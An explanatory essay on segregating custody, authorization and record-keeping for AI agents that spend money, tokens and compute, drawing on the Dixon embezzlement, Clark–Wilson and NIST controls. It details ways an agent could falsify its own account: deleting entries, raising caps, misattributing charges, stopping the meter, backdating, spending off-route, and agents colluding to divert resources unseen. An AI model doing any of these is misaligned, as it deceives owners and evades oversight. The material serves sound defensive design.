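# Segregation of duties between AI agents and the systems that account for their resources

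## Custody, authorization and record-keeping, from accounting to AI agents

Segregation of duties is a rule of internal control, the procedures an organization uses to protect its assets and keep its accounts reliable. Under the rule, one person holds an asset, another approves its use, and a third keeps the record of it. Where there are enough staff, a fourth compares that record with evidence from outside. Accountants have long applied the rule to cash, stock and payroll. Since the 1980s, computer security specialists have also applied it to data and to the permissions of the people who change data.

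The same rule applies to AI agents. An agent is an AI model with tools, run by a program that turns its outputs into actions. Many agents can now make purchases, start jobs on rented computers, and use tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers of AI models measure and bill their service. Someone has to set a limit on how much an agent may use, and a system has to count what it does use. If the agent can alter the limit or the count, its owner can rely on neither. The owner must therefore decide which credentials and permissions to withhold so that the agent can do its work without being able to change either one.

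### Four duties, and what each pair allows

Custody is the power to use or move a resource. Authorization is the power to allow its use, including the power to set limits. Record-keeping is the power to write the entries that show who used what and who approved it. Reconciliation means comparing the internal record with an independent one, such as a bank statement or a supplier's bill.

These duties are kept apart because, as Ferroni (2016) puts it in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, nobody should be in a position both to commit an error or fraud and to conceal it in the normal course of work. The rule covers errors as well as fraud, so it implies no suspicion of anyone's motives. Lists of the duties vary a little. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued for federal agencies by Congress's audit office, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO),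 separates authority, custody and accounting. The University of Southern Mississippi's *Can an Internal Control be Compromised?* adds reconciliation and allows each employee only one of the four duties "in a perfect internal control environment", but notes that no such environment exists.

Someone who both holds an asset and keeps its records can steal it and hide the theft. A cashier who opens the mail and also posts receipts to customers' accounts can pocket a check and still mark the customer's bill as paid. The customer gets no reminder and has no reason to complain. For this reason, the University of Rochester's *Typical Findings*, a list of common control weaknesses, bars the person who prepares deposits from posting receipts.

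When one employee has both custody and authorization, Ferroni calls the risk embezzlement. The employee can approve and pay an invoice from her own company, and an honest bookkeeper will record the payment because it has a proper approval attached. The books are then accurate even though the approval is worthless as a check. An employee with authorization and record-keeping has no access to the money, so she needs a friend to receive it. She can approve an inflated bill from the friend's firm and record the excess under a heading that nobody reads.

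How well reconciliation works depends on how independent the two records are. Western Illinois University's *Internal Auditing* describes it as a comparison of similar records that different people maintain. A cashier who reconciles her own till is the first to see a shortage and can explain it away. Even an honest bookkeeper who checks his own entries can leave a wrong figure uncorrected for years. A manager who reconciles payments he approved is likely to approve them again, though Ferroni is fairly relaxed about this combination and notes that companies often give authorization and verification to the same authority.

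Ferroni also accepts that a business may combine custody with record-keeping to save money, as long as someone independent authorizes or verifies the transactions. In some systems the two cannot be separated, because recording a transaction triggers an automatic payment and whoever makes the entry also moves the money. This is common in software. The theory is also less settled than the textbooks suggest. *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties*, which Kobelsky presented at an accounting conference in 2014, found significant differences between the theoretical model, the one in teaching materials and auditing standards, and what organizations commonly do.

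Employees can defeat even a full separation of duties by colluding. GAO concedes that, because of this, managers cannot absolutely prevent the override of controls. If an agency has too few people to divide the work, GAO expects managers to design other controls instead.

### The comptroller of Dixon, Illinois

Dixon is a city of about 15,700 people, roughly 100 miles from Chicago. Rita Crundwell joined its finance department in 1970, while still in high school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983. She handled all the city's finances from then until her arrest in April 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012).

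On December 18, 1990, Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She named it "RSCDA – Reserve Fund", after a sewer development account that the city did not have. For more than twenty years she moved public money through the city's ordinary accounts into this one and spent it on horses, houses, vehicles and credit card bills. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* puts the total at $53,740,394, or about $3,400 for every resident. She took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008. In budget meetings during those years, she blamed the city's shortage of funds on the economy and on late payments from the state.

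Crundwell's transactions on September 8, 2009 show how the three duties worked together. She wrote checks for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and deposited both in the Capital Development Fund, a genuine city account. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 check payable to "Treasurer" and deposited it in the secret account. To explain the payment, she forged an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. She then transferred $225,000 to her horse business to cover a check she had already written for a quarter horse. She had custody of the money, which let her write the checks, and in practice she also had authorization, because she needed no one else's approval. The invoice was part of record-keeping, and was one of 159 she forged to satisfy the city's auditors.

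Dixon's auditors did see documents, but for the payments into the secret account, Crundwell supplied both the entries and the invoices. The bank's statements would have exposed her, but they came by mail, which she collected. When she was away, she had a relative or another employee set her mail aside.

In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid vacation on top of her four paid weeks. The city employee who stood in for her requested all of the city's bank statements, reviewed them, and took the records of the RSCDA account to the mayor, who had not known that the account existed. The mayor reported Crundwell to law enforcement that fall. She had not written the bank statements, and one request for them was enough to expose what she had concealed for two decades. Southern Illinois University System's *Internal Controls* lists mandatory vacations among its detective controls, which reveal problems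 after they occur. Crundwell's absence served that purpose in Dixon more or less by accident.

In February 2013, a federal judge sentenced Crundwell to 19 years and 7 months in prison. By then the U.S. Marshals Service had raised about $12.4 million by selling her horses and other property, less than a quarter of the loss, with some real estate still to sell. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones because losses like this are hard to recover.

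### How computing took over the rule

Early work on computer security owed much to the military, which was mainly concerned with secrecy, or who may read a document. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, which argued that businesses care at least as much about integrity, or who may change a document and how. A clerk can do limited harm by reading a balance but can steal by altering it. Their scheme, which became known as the Clark–Wilson model, turns bookkeeping practice into rules that a computer can enforce.

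The model designates the data that matter, such as account balances, as "constrained data items". Users can change these only by running an approved program, called a "transformation procedure", which must take the data from one valid state to another. For example, a transfer procedure subtracts a sum from one account and adds it to another, or else changes nothing. A separate verification procedure checks that the data are valid at a given moment, much as a bookkeeper checks that debits equal credits. Input from outside, such as typed text, does not count as valid until a procedure has accepted it.

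Each permission in the model is a triple (u, p, D), which means that user u may run procedure p on the data items in the set D. When a user makes a request, the system confirms the user's identity and refuses the request unless it finds a matching triple. An ordinary file permission links a user to a file, so anyone who may write to the payroll file may write anything in it. With triples, a company can let a clerk run "record hours" and a manager run "approve hours" on the same timesheets, without letting either do the other's part.

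Someone still has to certify that each procedure does what it should. Under the model, the certifier may not run that procedure. If user u certifies procedure p, the system may not contain a triple (u, p, D) for any D. Otherwise a programmer could approve a payment routine with a hidden exception and then use that exception. Only the certifier may change the list of users attached to a procedure. Each procedure must also log enough detail for someone to reconstruct the operation later. The triples as a whole must respect the separation of duties.

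Clark and Wilson relied on that last requirement, divided duties, because procedures can keep the books consistent with one another but cannot ensure that they match what actually happened. Crundwell's $350,000 payment would have passed as a well-formed transaction, since the money left one account and arrived in another with an invoice on file. If several people each handle one part of a transaction, they would all have to agree to falsify it.

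That October, two professional societies joined the National Computer Security Center and the National Bureau of Standards in a three-day workshop responding to the paper, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, as the Bureau is now called, publishes the current official form of the rule in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Two of those controls matter most here.

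NIST's control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separate individuals, and then to define access permissions that support that separation. In its commentary, NIST adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. It also tells organizations to consider all of their systems together, because a violation can span several of them. For example, a permission to pay on one system and a permission to edit the books on another may each look harmless to the person who grants it.

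Under control AU-9, an organization must protect its audit records, log settings and logging tools against unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and must alert designated staff when it detects any of these. For stronger protection, the control's enhancements include storing the records on a physically separate system, keeping them on write-once media, using cryptographic checks that reveal changes, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. An organization can also limit the management of logging to a small subset of its privileged users. NIST's reason, which would also apply in accounting, is that privileged users who are subject to an audit may inhibit it or modify its records.

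AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, and an AI agent is not an individual in that sense. The neighboring control on least privilege, AC-6, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. The difference matters when one agent works for several people. Suppose a company keeps its buyer and its bookkeeper apart, as AC-5 requires, but both hand routine work to the same agent under their own logins. The agent can then carry out both duties, even though they are still separate on the organization chart.

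### The duties around an agent that spends

Applying the rule to agents requires a few more terms. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and can block them. A credential is a key, login or digital pass that lets its holder act on a system. A meter measures resource use and reports it to the ledger, the official record of usage entries and balances. A cap limits how much an agent may use in a given period or on a given task. A resource account consists of the cap, usage entries and balance for one agent or one group of agents.

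For example, an agent has 300,000 tokens left of its daily cap of 2 million and requests a call to a model. The harness checks that the balance is sufficient and sends the call to the supplier with the necessary credential. The meter counts 12,000 tokens and reports them, and the balance in the ledger falls to 288,000. At the end of the month, someone in the finance department compares the ledger with the supplier's invoice. This sequence includes all four duties, which work in much the same way when the resource is money or machine time.

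| Duty | Money | Tokens | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Using a payment card or bank login | Using the key to a model supplier's service | Using the login that starts rented machines |
| Authorization | Setting the spending limit, approving a purchase | Setting the token cap | Setting the quota of machines and hours |
| Record-keeping | Posting each purchase and its approval | Metering each call and posting the count | Metering machine-hours and posting them |
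| Reconciliation | Comparing the ledger with the bank statement | Comparing the ledger with the supplier's invoice | Comparing the ledger with the cloud provider's bill |

An agent needs some form of custody to do anything useful. It can work without the other three duties, although it may well need to read its balance to plan. Reading and writing are separate permissions, and an enhancement to AU-9 covers this case by giving some users read-only access to audit information.

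The comparison with an office is inexact. A bookkeeper both observes a transaction and records it, whereas in a computer system the meter observes usage and the ledger stores the record. An agent with no access to the ledger could still falsify it by interfering with the meter, since the ledger would store the incorrect reading. Credentials also separate duties less finely than job descriptions do. If an administrator's key can both make model calls and raise the limit on them, an agent with that key has both custody and authorization, even if its owner only meant it to make the calls. A full list of the permissions to withhold therefore has to start from what each credential can do.

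Crundwell's methods have fairly close parallels with AI agents. Her secret bank account corresponds to an account with a supplier that the ledger does not cover. Her invoices correspond to the descriptions of purpose that an agent writes for its own expenses, and her control of the mail corresponds to a supplier's bill reaching only an inbox the agent manages. None of this requires the agent to be dishonest. An agent with write access to its usage log might delete entries while clearing disk space, and the owner would know no more than if it had hidden them on purpose.

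The problem is more serious in organizations made up of many agents, because a group that keeps its own books can gather resources its owners do not see. If 200 agents, each with a cap of 1 million tokens a day, diverted 2 percent of that allowance to another purpose and recorded it under their assigned tasks, they would have 4 million tokens a day for that purpose, enough to run four more agents at the full cap. The supplier's invoice would still match the ledger, since the total is correct and only the stated purpose is false. An owner who read the group's own summary would have no reason to look further. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, already covers this situation, because its rule denies the power to commit and conceal to any "group of employees" as well as to any one employee.

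There are three main views on who or what should hold the duties that an agent must not have. One is that software outside the agent should run the meter and ledger and refuse any use above the cap, whatever the agent tries. Another is that several agents should divide the duties as office staff do, so that one spends, another approves and a third keeps the books. This works only if the agents do not collude. The third view is that people should remain responsible for authorization, so that no agent can raise a limit or approve an exceptional expense without a human decision.

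## Which permissions would let an agent falsify its own account

All three views start from the same list of permissions that an agent must not have. An agent can falsify its account if it can change any figure used to calculate the ledger balance, or if it can spend resources without the meter recording it. The owner has to withhold every permission that allows either, including any that the agent could acquire later or use through another program.

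Consider an agent that buys supplies for a small laboratory. It has a cap of $500 a week, from Monday to Sunday, and a token allowance of 6 million for the same period. It may start up to three helper agents, whose use counts against the same account. The harness holds the payment card and makes a purchase only if the balance covers it. The ledger calculates that balance as follows:

balance = cap − sum of the entries that carry this week's date and the name of the agent or a helper

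The balance depends on the cap and on a set of entries, each with an amount, a date and a name. Any of these can be wrong, and the formula leaves out any purchase that was never entered. In most of the cases below, the agent spends $620 but its account shows $480.

### Six ways to make the account false

Suppose the agent has spent $480 by Thursday and needs a $140 pump for its task. The harness refuses the purchase because only $20 is left. If the agent can delete ledger entries, it can remove an earlier $140 purchase, lowering the recorded total to $340, and then buy the pump. The ledger shows $480 again, although the card charges total $620. Changing the earlier entry to zero would have the same effect. The agent needs permission to edit or delete entries to do this, and using that permission breaches record-keeping. The card statement would reveal the discrepancy because it lists both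 purchases.

An agent may not need to hold that permission itself. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler, the program that translates users' code, write to the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to write to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. A Clark–Wilson triple could have limited the compiler to its statistics file. An agent could do the same damage with a report generator or backup tool that saves its output wherever the caller specifies.

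If the agent's key also lets it set limits, the agent can breach authorization without making a false entry. It can raise the cap to $650 and spend $620. The ledger and the card statement will then agree, so the reconciler will find nothing wrong unless they also check the cap against the figure that the authorizer approved.

A cap can also rise under a rule the owner wrote. Suppose the limit goes up by $50 after each week without a disputed charge, to a maximum of $800. The agent cannot edit the cap, but its conduct supplies the evidence for raising it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that such evidence may determine how much of an approved limit is active at a given moment but must never raise the limit itself. By that reasoning, the owner has in effect approved $800, because the agent can reach that limit through its behavior. To guarantee a lower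 limit, the owner would have to make each increase depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature.

An entry can have the right amount and date but the wrong name. If the purchasing agent can choose which identity a purchase goes to, it can put the $140 pump on the account of the company's travel-booking agent. The purchasing agent's account then shows $480, and the card statement still matches the company's total. This too breaches the separation of record-keeping. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, explain how a system can allow this by accident. If the agent's software passes the caller's identity in a text field, and the approval system relies on that field, the agent chooses its own identity. They recommend taking the identity from the connection, which the agent opens with a short-lived credential.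 A separate service issues the credential after observing properties of the running program that the program cannot choose. An agent that has another agent's login is a bigger problem, because it also has custody of the other's allowance.

The agent may also be able to breach record-keeping by interfering with the meter. Suppose it can stop the meter's reporting process, and does so for an hour while it uses 1.7 million tokens. It uses 7.5 million tokens that week, but the ledger shows 5.8 million, which is within the allowance. If the agent instead has the key used to sign the meter's reports, it can report a $140 refund that no supplier made.

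Signatures protect against only some falsification. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, each ledger entry carries a signature and a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier entries, so changing an entry later creates a mismatch. They acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. A customer with an earlier copy could prove the change, but only afterwards. Oswal and Cadeddu also warn that a set of records can be incomplete even if each record passes every check. An owner who worries about suppressed reports therefore needs the meter to number them, so that a missing report leaves a gap in the numbering.

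Because the cap is weekly, an agent that controls dates has some control over the cap. If it can set the clock on the machine that dates the entries, it can give Sunday's $140 purchase Monday's date. This week's account then shows $480, but next week's starts with $140 already used. An agent that can restart the billing period can spend more overall. It can spend $480 by Wednesday, start a new period, and buy the pump with $360 left. Dating entries is part of record-keeping, but setting the period is part of authorization, because a $500 limit is incomplete without the period it covers. Designers can avoid giving the agent control over dates. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running groups of agents in which the host computer stamps the time and the sender on every message. The tool for sending messages has no field where an agent could enter a sender.

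The last way is to spend outside the metered route, which leaves the cap and all the entries correct. For example, the agent spends $480 with the harness's card and $140 through an online store where someone has saved another card. The meter doesn't record the $140, so the ledger shows $480. An agent can do this with any payment login, supplier key or prepaid credit outside the metered route, or with permission to open a new account. This breaches custody, because the owner meant the agent to use only what the meter counts. To find the missing $140, the reconciler must know that the store account exists and get the store's records.

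### Who may hold each permission

The table below divides the permissions among four holders. "Meter" stands for the whole record-keeping system, including the program that posts entries to the ledger. "Read only" means the holder can see the item or result but cannot change it.

| Permission | Agent | Meter | Authorizer | Reconciler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend through the metered route | allow | withhold | withhold | withhold |
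| Start helpers with no wider permissions | allow | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| Add usage entries | read only | allow | read only | read only |
| Set the name and date on an entry | read only | allow | read only | read only |
| Edit or delete past entries | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| Sign and send usage reports | withhold | allow | withhold | withhold |
| Set the cap and billing period | read only | read only | allow | read only |
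| Set the clock | read only | read only | read only | read only |
| Approve a new card or supplier account | withhold | withhold | allow | read only |
| Receive the supplier's bill | withhold | withhold | read only | read only |
| File a request or dispute | allow | withhold | read only | allow |
| Approve a correction | withhold | withhold | allow | read only |
| Post an approved correction | read only | allow | read only | read only |
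| Record the result of a reconciliation | withhold | withhold | read only | allow |

None of the four may edit or delete a past entry. They correct a mistake by adding a new entry, which leaves the old one visible. They also don't set the clock, since an outside time service can do that.

An agent may need to read its own balance for planning, and this is usually safe because reading changes nothing in the formula. In L3M, the agent can neither read nor write the file that holds its budget, but the harness sends the model short notes about budget changes. The main risk in read access is that it can reveal how the reconciler works. If the reconciler ignores differences below $10, an agent that knows this also knows how large an error can go unnoticed. Entries for other teams' agents may be confidential for ordinary business reasons.

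An agent should not have permission to write to its own ledger, even to correct a real error. Suppose a supplier charges twice for a $60 box of gloves, so the ledger shows $360 when the agent should have spent $300. If the agent could post a $60 credit, the account would be correct at once. But the same permission would let it post a $140 credit for a pump that arrived and works, and the entry itself would not show that this credit was false. The agent should instead file a dispute with the order number. The authorizer checks with the supplier and approves the credit, and the meter posts it. Until then, the agent has $60 less to spend than it should.

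A request for a higher cap works the same way, since it changes no figure until the authorizer acts on it. Similarly, no party in Eisenach and colleagues' system that can initiate an action may also authorize it.

The strength of a dispute depends on the evidence behind it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the AI provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that travels with every request and appears in every company's records. If the laboratory did this, its authorizer could check which approved task the pump belonged to without relying on the agent's description.

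### Reach and the closure test

An owner who compares the agent's permissions with the table may still miss a way around them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the settings of three coding agents matched what the agents could do. It used a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks its ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode because other routes stayed open, including helpers that could edit files. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes access to the command line entirely, and the number of possible outcomes there fell from 552 to 76. These counts are minimums, since the researchers may have missed some routes.

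The owner needs to know the agent's reach, which means every permission it has directly or can obtain through grants, other agents it creates or code it can change. To define this precisely, let D(x) be the set of permissions that an agent or program x holds directly. The reach of agent a, written R(a), is the smallest set that meets four conditions:

1. R(a) contains everything in D(a).
2. If R(a) contains the power to grant a permission p, it also contains p.
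3. If R(a) contains the power to create an agent b, it also contains everything in D(b).
4. If R(a) contains the power to change the code of a program q, it also contains everything in D(q).

Mathematicians call a set like this a closure. To calculate it, the owner starts with D(a), adds whatever the last three conditions require, and repeats this with the larger set until nothing new appears. The process must end because the system has finitely many permissions.

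Let W be the withheld set, which contains every power the table denies the agent. The direct test checks that D(a) and W share no members (D(a) ∩ W = ∅). The closure test checks that R(a) ∩ W = ∅. Only the closure test is sufficient, because the agent's reach must exclude W.

The following configuration passes the direct test and fails the closure test:

- The purchasing agent can buy through the harness, read its balance and create a "builder" helper.
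- The builder can run tests and change a nightly clean-up script.
- The clean-up script can read the ledger and delete entries that look like duplicates.

The purchasing agent has no direct permission in W. The first round of the calculation adds the builder's permissions, including the power to change the script. The second round adds the script's permissions, including the power to delete ledger entries, which is in W. The agent could therefore have its builder rewrite the script to remove the $140 entry overnight. Each of the three settings has a legitimate purpose, and three different people may have approved them. Since the purchasing agent has no forbidden permission to revoke, the owner has to remove either the script's power to delete or the builder's power to change the script.

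The calculation also depends on an accurate list of direct permissions. Tymshare's list would have included users' permission to run the compiler, but not the compiler's ability to write to the billing file at their request. D(a) has to include whatever a program will do for the agent with the program's own permissions.

The fourth condition matters a good deal for agents that extend themselves. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four agents of the kind that can install outside add-ons or modify their own code. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An agent that can change the code blocking its access to a file can give itself that access.

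The third condition adds nothing if every helper has only permissions that its creator already has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes this a formal rule, so a helper may not exceed its creator in purpose, types of data, operations or destinations. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed. For a longer chain, *Agent-ZTA* (2026) limits the last agent to operations that every link in the chain permits, and describes this kind of narrowing as already established. In practice, designers often omit this narrowing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a helper asked to summarize something, which should not inherit the power to write.

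In L3M, the harness compares each request for a helper with the creator's current permissions and refuses any request that exceeds them, rather than silently trimming it. No agent can grant itself permissions. Eisenach and colleagues proved these properties for the code that performs the checks, but their guarantee for a whole family of agents holds only until a person grants an additional permission. An owner who gives a helper an extra permission therefore has to run the closure test again.

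Spending limits need a further rule because, unlike permissions, they add up. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $200 of its $500 and starts three helpers. If the harness only checks that no helper's limit exceeds the $300 remaining, it will accept a limit of $300 for each. If it also tracks the four limits separately, the group can spend another $1,200. The harness has to deduct each helper's share from the agent's balance, so that three shares of $100 leave the agent with nothing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes a rule that a helper's budget may not exceed what remains of its creator's.

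L3M treats these shares as loans, measured in model calls instead of dollars, and refuses any loan larger than the lender's remaining budget. The proof that a family of agents cannot exceed its original budget covers one batch of loans, and Eisenach and colleagues note that later loans and repayments would need further work. Repayment is easy to get wrong. A helper that has used $80 of its $100 should return $20 when it closes. If the harness returns the full $100, the agent can spend the same $80 again.

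Calculating which permissions an agent can obtain is much easier than calculating everything it could do with them. Zhang and Zhang define an "effective-authority closure" as the set of all effects that an agent could produce through some finite sequence of permitted actions. If those actions include running arbitrary commands, no program can compute this set exactly in every case, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Zhang and Zhang recommend overestimating the set. For example, an owner can treat access to a command line as if it included every permission of the login under which the commands run. This will rule out some safe configurations.

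### Whether the agent may ever hold both permissions

Administrators can keep conflicting permissions apart in two main ways. Static separation prevents a user from ever holding both permissions, while dynamic separation lets a user hold both but not use both on the same transaction. The distinction comes from research on role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles, such as buyer or bookkeeper, and assign users to those roles.

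A proposed NIST standard for role-based access control (Ferraiolo, 2001) gives an example of static separation in which one role requests expenditures, another approves them, and the organization may forbid anyone to have both. In general, the rule specifies a set of roles and a number n, and no user may have n or more roles from the set. Roles inherited through another role also count, which anticipates part of the idea of reach.

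In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) considered static separation too rigid to reflect how organizations work, since employees often have legitimate reasons to act in two conflicting roles. They described several looser forms. One lets an employee hold both roles but not act on anything she has already acted on. A more flexible form, which depends on a history of each user's actions, lets her perform several steps on the same order, but not all of them. Two managers can then each request and approve expenses, provided that neither approves her own.

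The proposed standard uses "dynamic separation" for a weaker rule, under which a user may not activate both roles in the same session. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that this does not separate duties. A user can log in as the buyer, place an order, log out, and log in again as the approver. An agent may start many sessions in an hour, so a limit on each session would offer little protection.

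A resource account needs static separation between the agent's power to spend and every permission in the withheld set. Even proper dynamic separation would fail, because every purchase draws on the same balance. Suppose the group has spent $480, including $140 by one of the helpers. The purchasing agent deletes the helper's entry, which a dynamic rule allows because the agent took no part in that purchase. It then buys the $140 pump and leaves the pump's entry alone. The agent has never used both permissions on the same transaction, but the account shows $480 when the group has spent $620.

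Dynamic separation also requires a reliable history of who did what, and an agent that can edit the ledger may be able to edit that history too. Even with an accurate history, the agent could start a helper under a new name, and the system would treat the two as different users. The flexibility that Simon and Zurko wanted is also less useful here. A small office may have only two people to share four jobs, but the owner of an agent can run a separate program to keep the ledger at little cost.

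Li and colleagues define static separation precisely. For a task that needs permissions p₁ to pₙ and at least k users, the system is safe if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them. In one of their examples, a purchase takes four permissions and is supposed to need three people. Alice works in the warehouse and finance, and Bob works in accounting and quality control. Together they have all four permissions, so the system is unsafe even though neither could complete the purchase alone.

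For a resource account, the task is to spend money and falsify the record of it, and it should require at least two users (k = 2). This is quick to check because the owner can examine each user separately. For larger values of k, no known method is fast in every case. Li and colleagues also found that it is just as hard in general to check whether a set of rules about conflicting roles enforces the separation, even when each rule only bars users from having two particular roles together. An owner would do better to check the permissions directly than to rely on role names such as "buyer" and "bookkeeper".

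For agents, this check has to cover everything each one can do, including through other agents, rather than only the permissions it holds itself. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could hold the power to spend while its helper held the power to edit the records, and the two would pass as separate users. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can in effect approve its own request by sending it through another agent.

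The separation must also last over time. In another example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order and then loses the permission to order. An administrator later gives him permission to authorize payments, and he pays for his own order without ever having had both permissions at once. Similarly, an owner should not make an agent that made purchases on Monday the bookkeeper on Wednesday while that week's account is still open. The purchasing role should end only after the reconciler has compared the week's entries with the card statement.

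Dynamic separation can still work for the people who authorize spending. The laboratory's two managers could each ask for a higher cap and approve the other's request, as long as the system can identify them reliably and no agent can access the record of their approvals.

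## The case for a meter and ledger enforced outside the agent

If the laboratory's owner writes the cap of $500 a week into the purchasing agent's instructions, the agent has to enforce its own limit. This would probably work in most weeks, but it fails when the agent loses count of its helpers' purchases, mistakes an order confirmation for a refund, or reads on a supplier's web page that the cap has gone up. The same mistake that leads the agent to overspend can also keep it from noticing that it has passed the cap.

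Supporters of outside enforcement conclude that a limit holds only if it is enforced by software the agent cannot modify. The harness compares the price with the balance and approves or refuses the payment, regardless of what the agent believes or argues. Supporters therefore don't need to estimate how honest or capable the agent is. Oswal and Cadeddu note that alignment, or how well a model's aims match its owner's, is a property of the model, while authority is a property of the deployment. Even a perfectly aligned agent therefore needs limits on its authority. Eisenach and colleagues were more pessimistic when they designed L3M, Amazon's system for running groups of agents. They assumed that the model fully obeys text planted by an attacker, then examined what it could still do.

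### Anderson's three tests

The idea comes from a study of computer security that James P. Anderson wrote for the U.S. Air Force in 1972. Anderson described a reference monitor, a check that stands between programs and the resources they want to use, and set three requirements for it:

- It must check every access, so that no request can go around it.
- The programs it checks must not be able to alter it.
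- It must be small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to agents' current defenses. A rule in a prompt fails all of them. The agent can bypass the $500 rule, because nothing else stops the purchase if the model overlooks it. Outsiders can tamper with the rule, because it reaches the model as text, along with invoices and web pages whose text may override it. Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in the written security guidance of the agents they studied. Only the model applies that guidance, so later text can cancel it. Nobody can verify the prompt rule either, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behavior nobody can fully inspect.

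The table shows how Li and colleagues graded four kinds of defense.

| Defense | Checks every access | Resists tampering | Can be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | no | no | no |
| Training the model to rank some instructions above others | partly | no | no |
| Program that intercepts tool calls | yes | yes | partly |
| Sandbox run by the host computer | yes | yes | yes |

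The "yes" for a program that intercepts tool calls applies only to calls that pass through it, as Li and colleagues also note. An agent could still spend money with a card saved in an online store. Placing the check outside the agent is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the owner still has to find the other routes.

A spending cap suits a reference monitor better than most rules do, because enforcing it takes only addition and a comparison. A programmer can read the whole check in a few minutes. A harness that had to decide whether an experiment needed a pump would be much harder to verify and would probably need another model to make the judgment.

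Many developers put their checks inside the agent's own program. This is an improvement on a prompt because the check is ordinary code, but Oswal and Cadeddu call it the structurally weakest arrangement. A fault that crashes the agent can also crash the check, and the same team changes both in the same release, under the same deadlines. A record from inside the agent is also poor evidence in a dispute, since it comes from the party whose conduct is in question.

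### Two precedents

Operating systems and cloud providers have long allocated resources to users who aren't fully trusted. Linux does this with control groups, which divide a computer's processes into a tree and limit the memory, processor time and other resources that each branch can use. Each group has a directory of files, including one that holds its memory limit and another that shows its current memory use.

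A Linux administrator can delegate a control group to an ordinary user, who may then create subgroups, move processes between them and set their limits. According to the kernel's own documentation, Heo's *Control Group v2* (2015), the user should not be able to write the files that set the delegated group's own limits, because those files control how the parent's resources are shared out. Nothing the user sets up inside the group can escape the parent's restrictions.

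Suppose the delegated group may use 8 GB of memory, and its user creates two subgroups with limits of 6 GB each. Linux allows this even though the limits add up to 12 GB. The kernel also charges each subgroup's memory to the parent, so together they can never use more than 8 GB. An owner of agents could do the same with money. The harness would give each of three helpers a $300 limit, but check every purchase against both that helper's limit and the $300 the whole group has left. This is more flexible than dividing the money in advance, because a busy helper can use what an idle one doesn't spend. But a helper can't count on its $300, because the others may spend it first.

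The second precedent, which is closer to bookkeeping, comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A company can group its AWS accounts into an organization, in which one management account pays the charges of all the member accounts. The management account can also set up an organization trail, which logs activity in every member account. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, users in a member account can see that the trail exists, but they cannot delete it, turn logging on or off, or change which events it records. A team with a member account can start as many machines as its permissions allow without gaining any control over the bill or the log.

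A company that runs its agents only in member accounts gets this separation without building anything, but loses it if an agent can log in to the management account. In both precedents, someone at the top can still change everything, and the protection applies only to those below.

### What coding agents lack

According to *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), most agents have no such mechanism themselves. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of an operating system runs. The title refers to the finding that agents act by default with the full authority of the person who started them.

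Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents, using research papers and the documentation and source code of five widely used agents. Only 11 mechanisms were present in essentially the same form. Another 26 existed but relied on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypasses, 14 worked differently, and 65 were missing.

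The mechanisms that the researchers found missing from agents included all six for resource accounting. Operating systems have five of these: limits on a single process, limits on a group of processes, disk quotas, limits on network traffic, and process accounting, which records how much each process used. The sixth is a quota for tokens. Process accounting may matter most to an owner who wants to know where the money went, because without it nobody can attribute an agent's consumption to a particular task.

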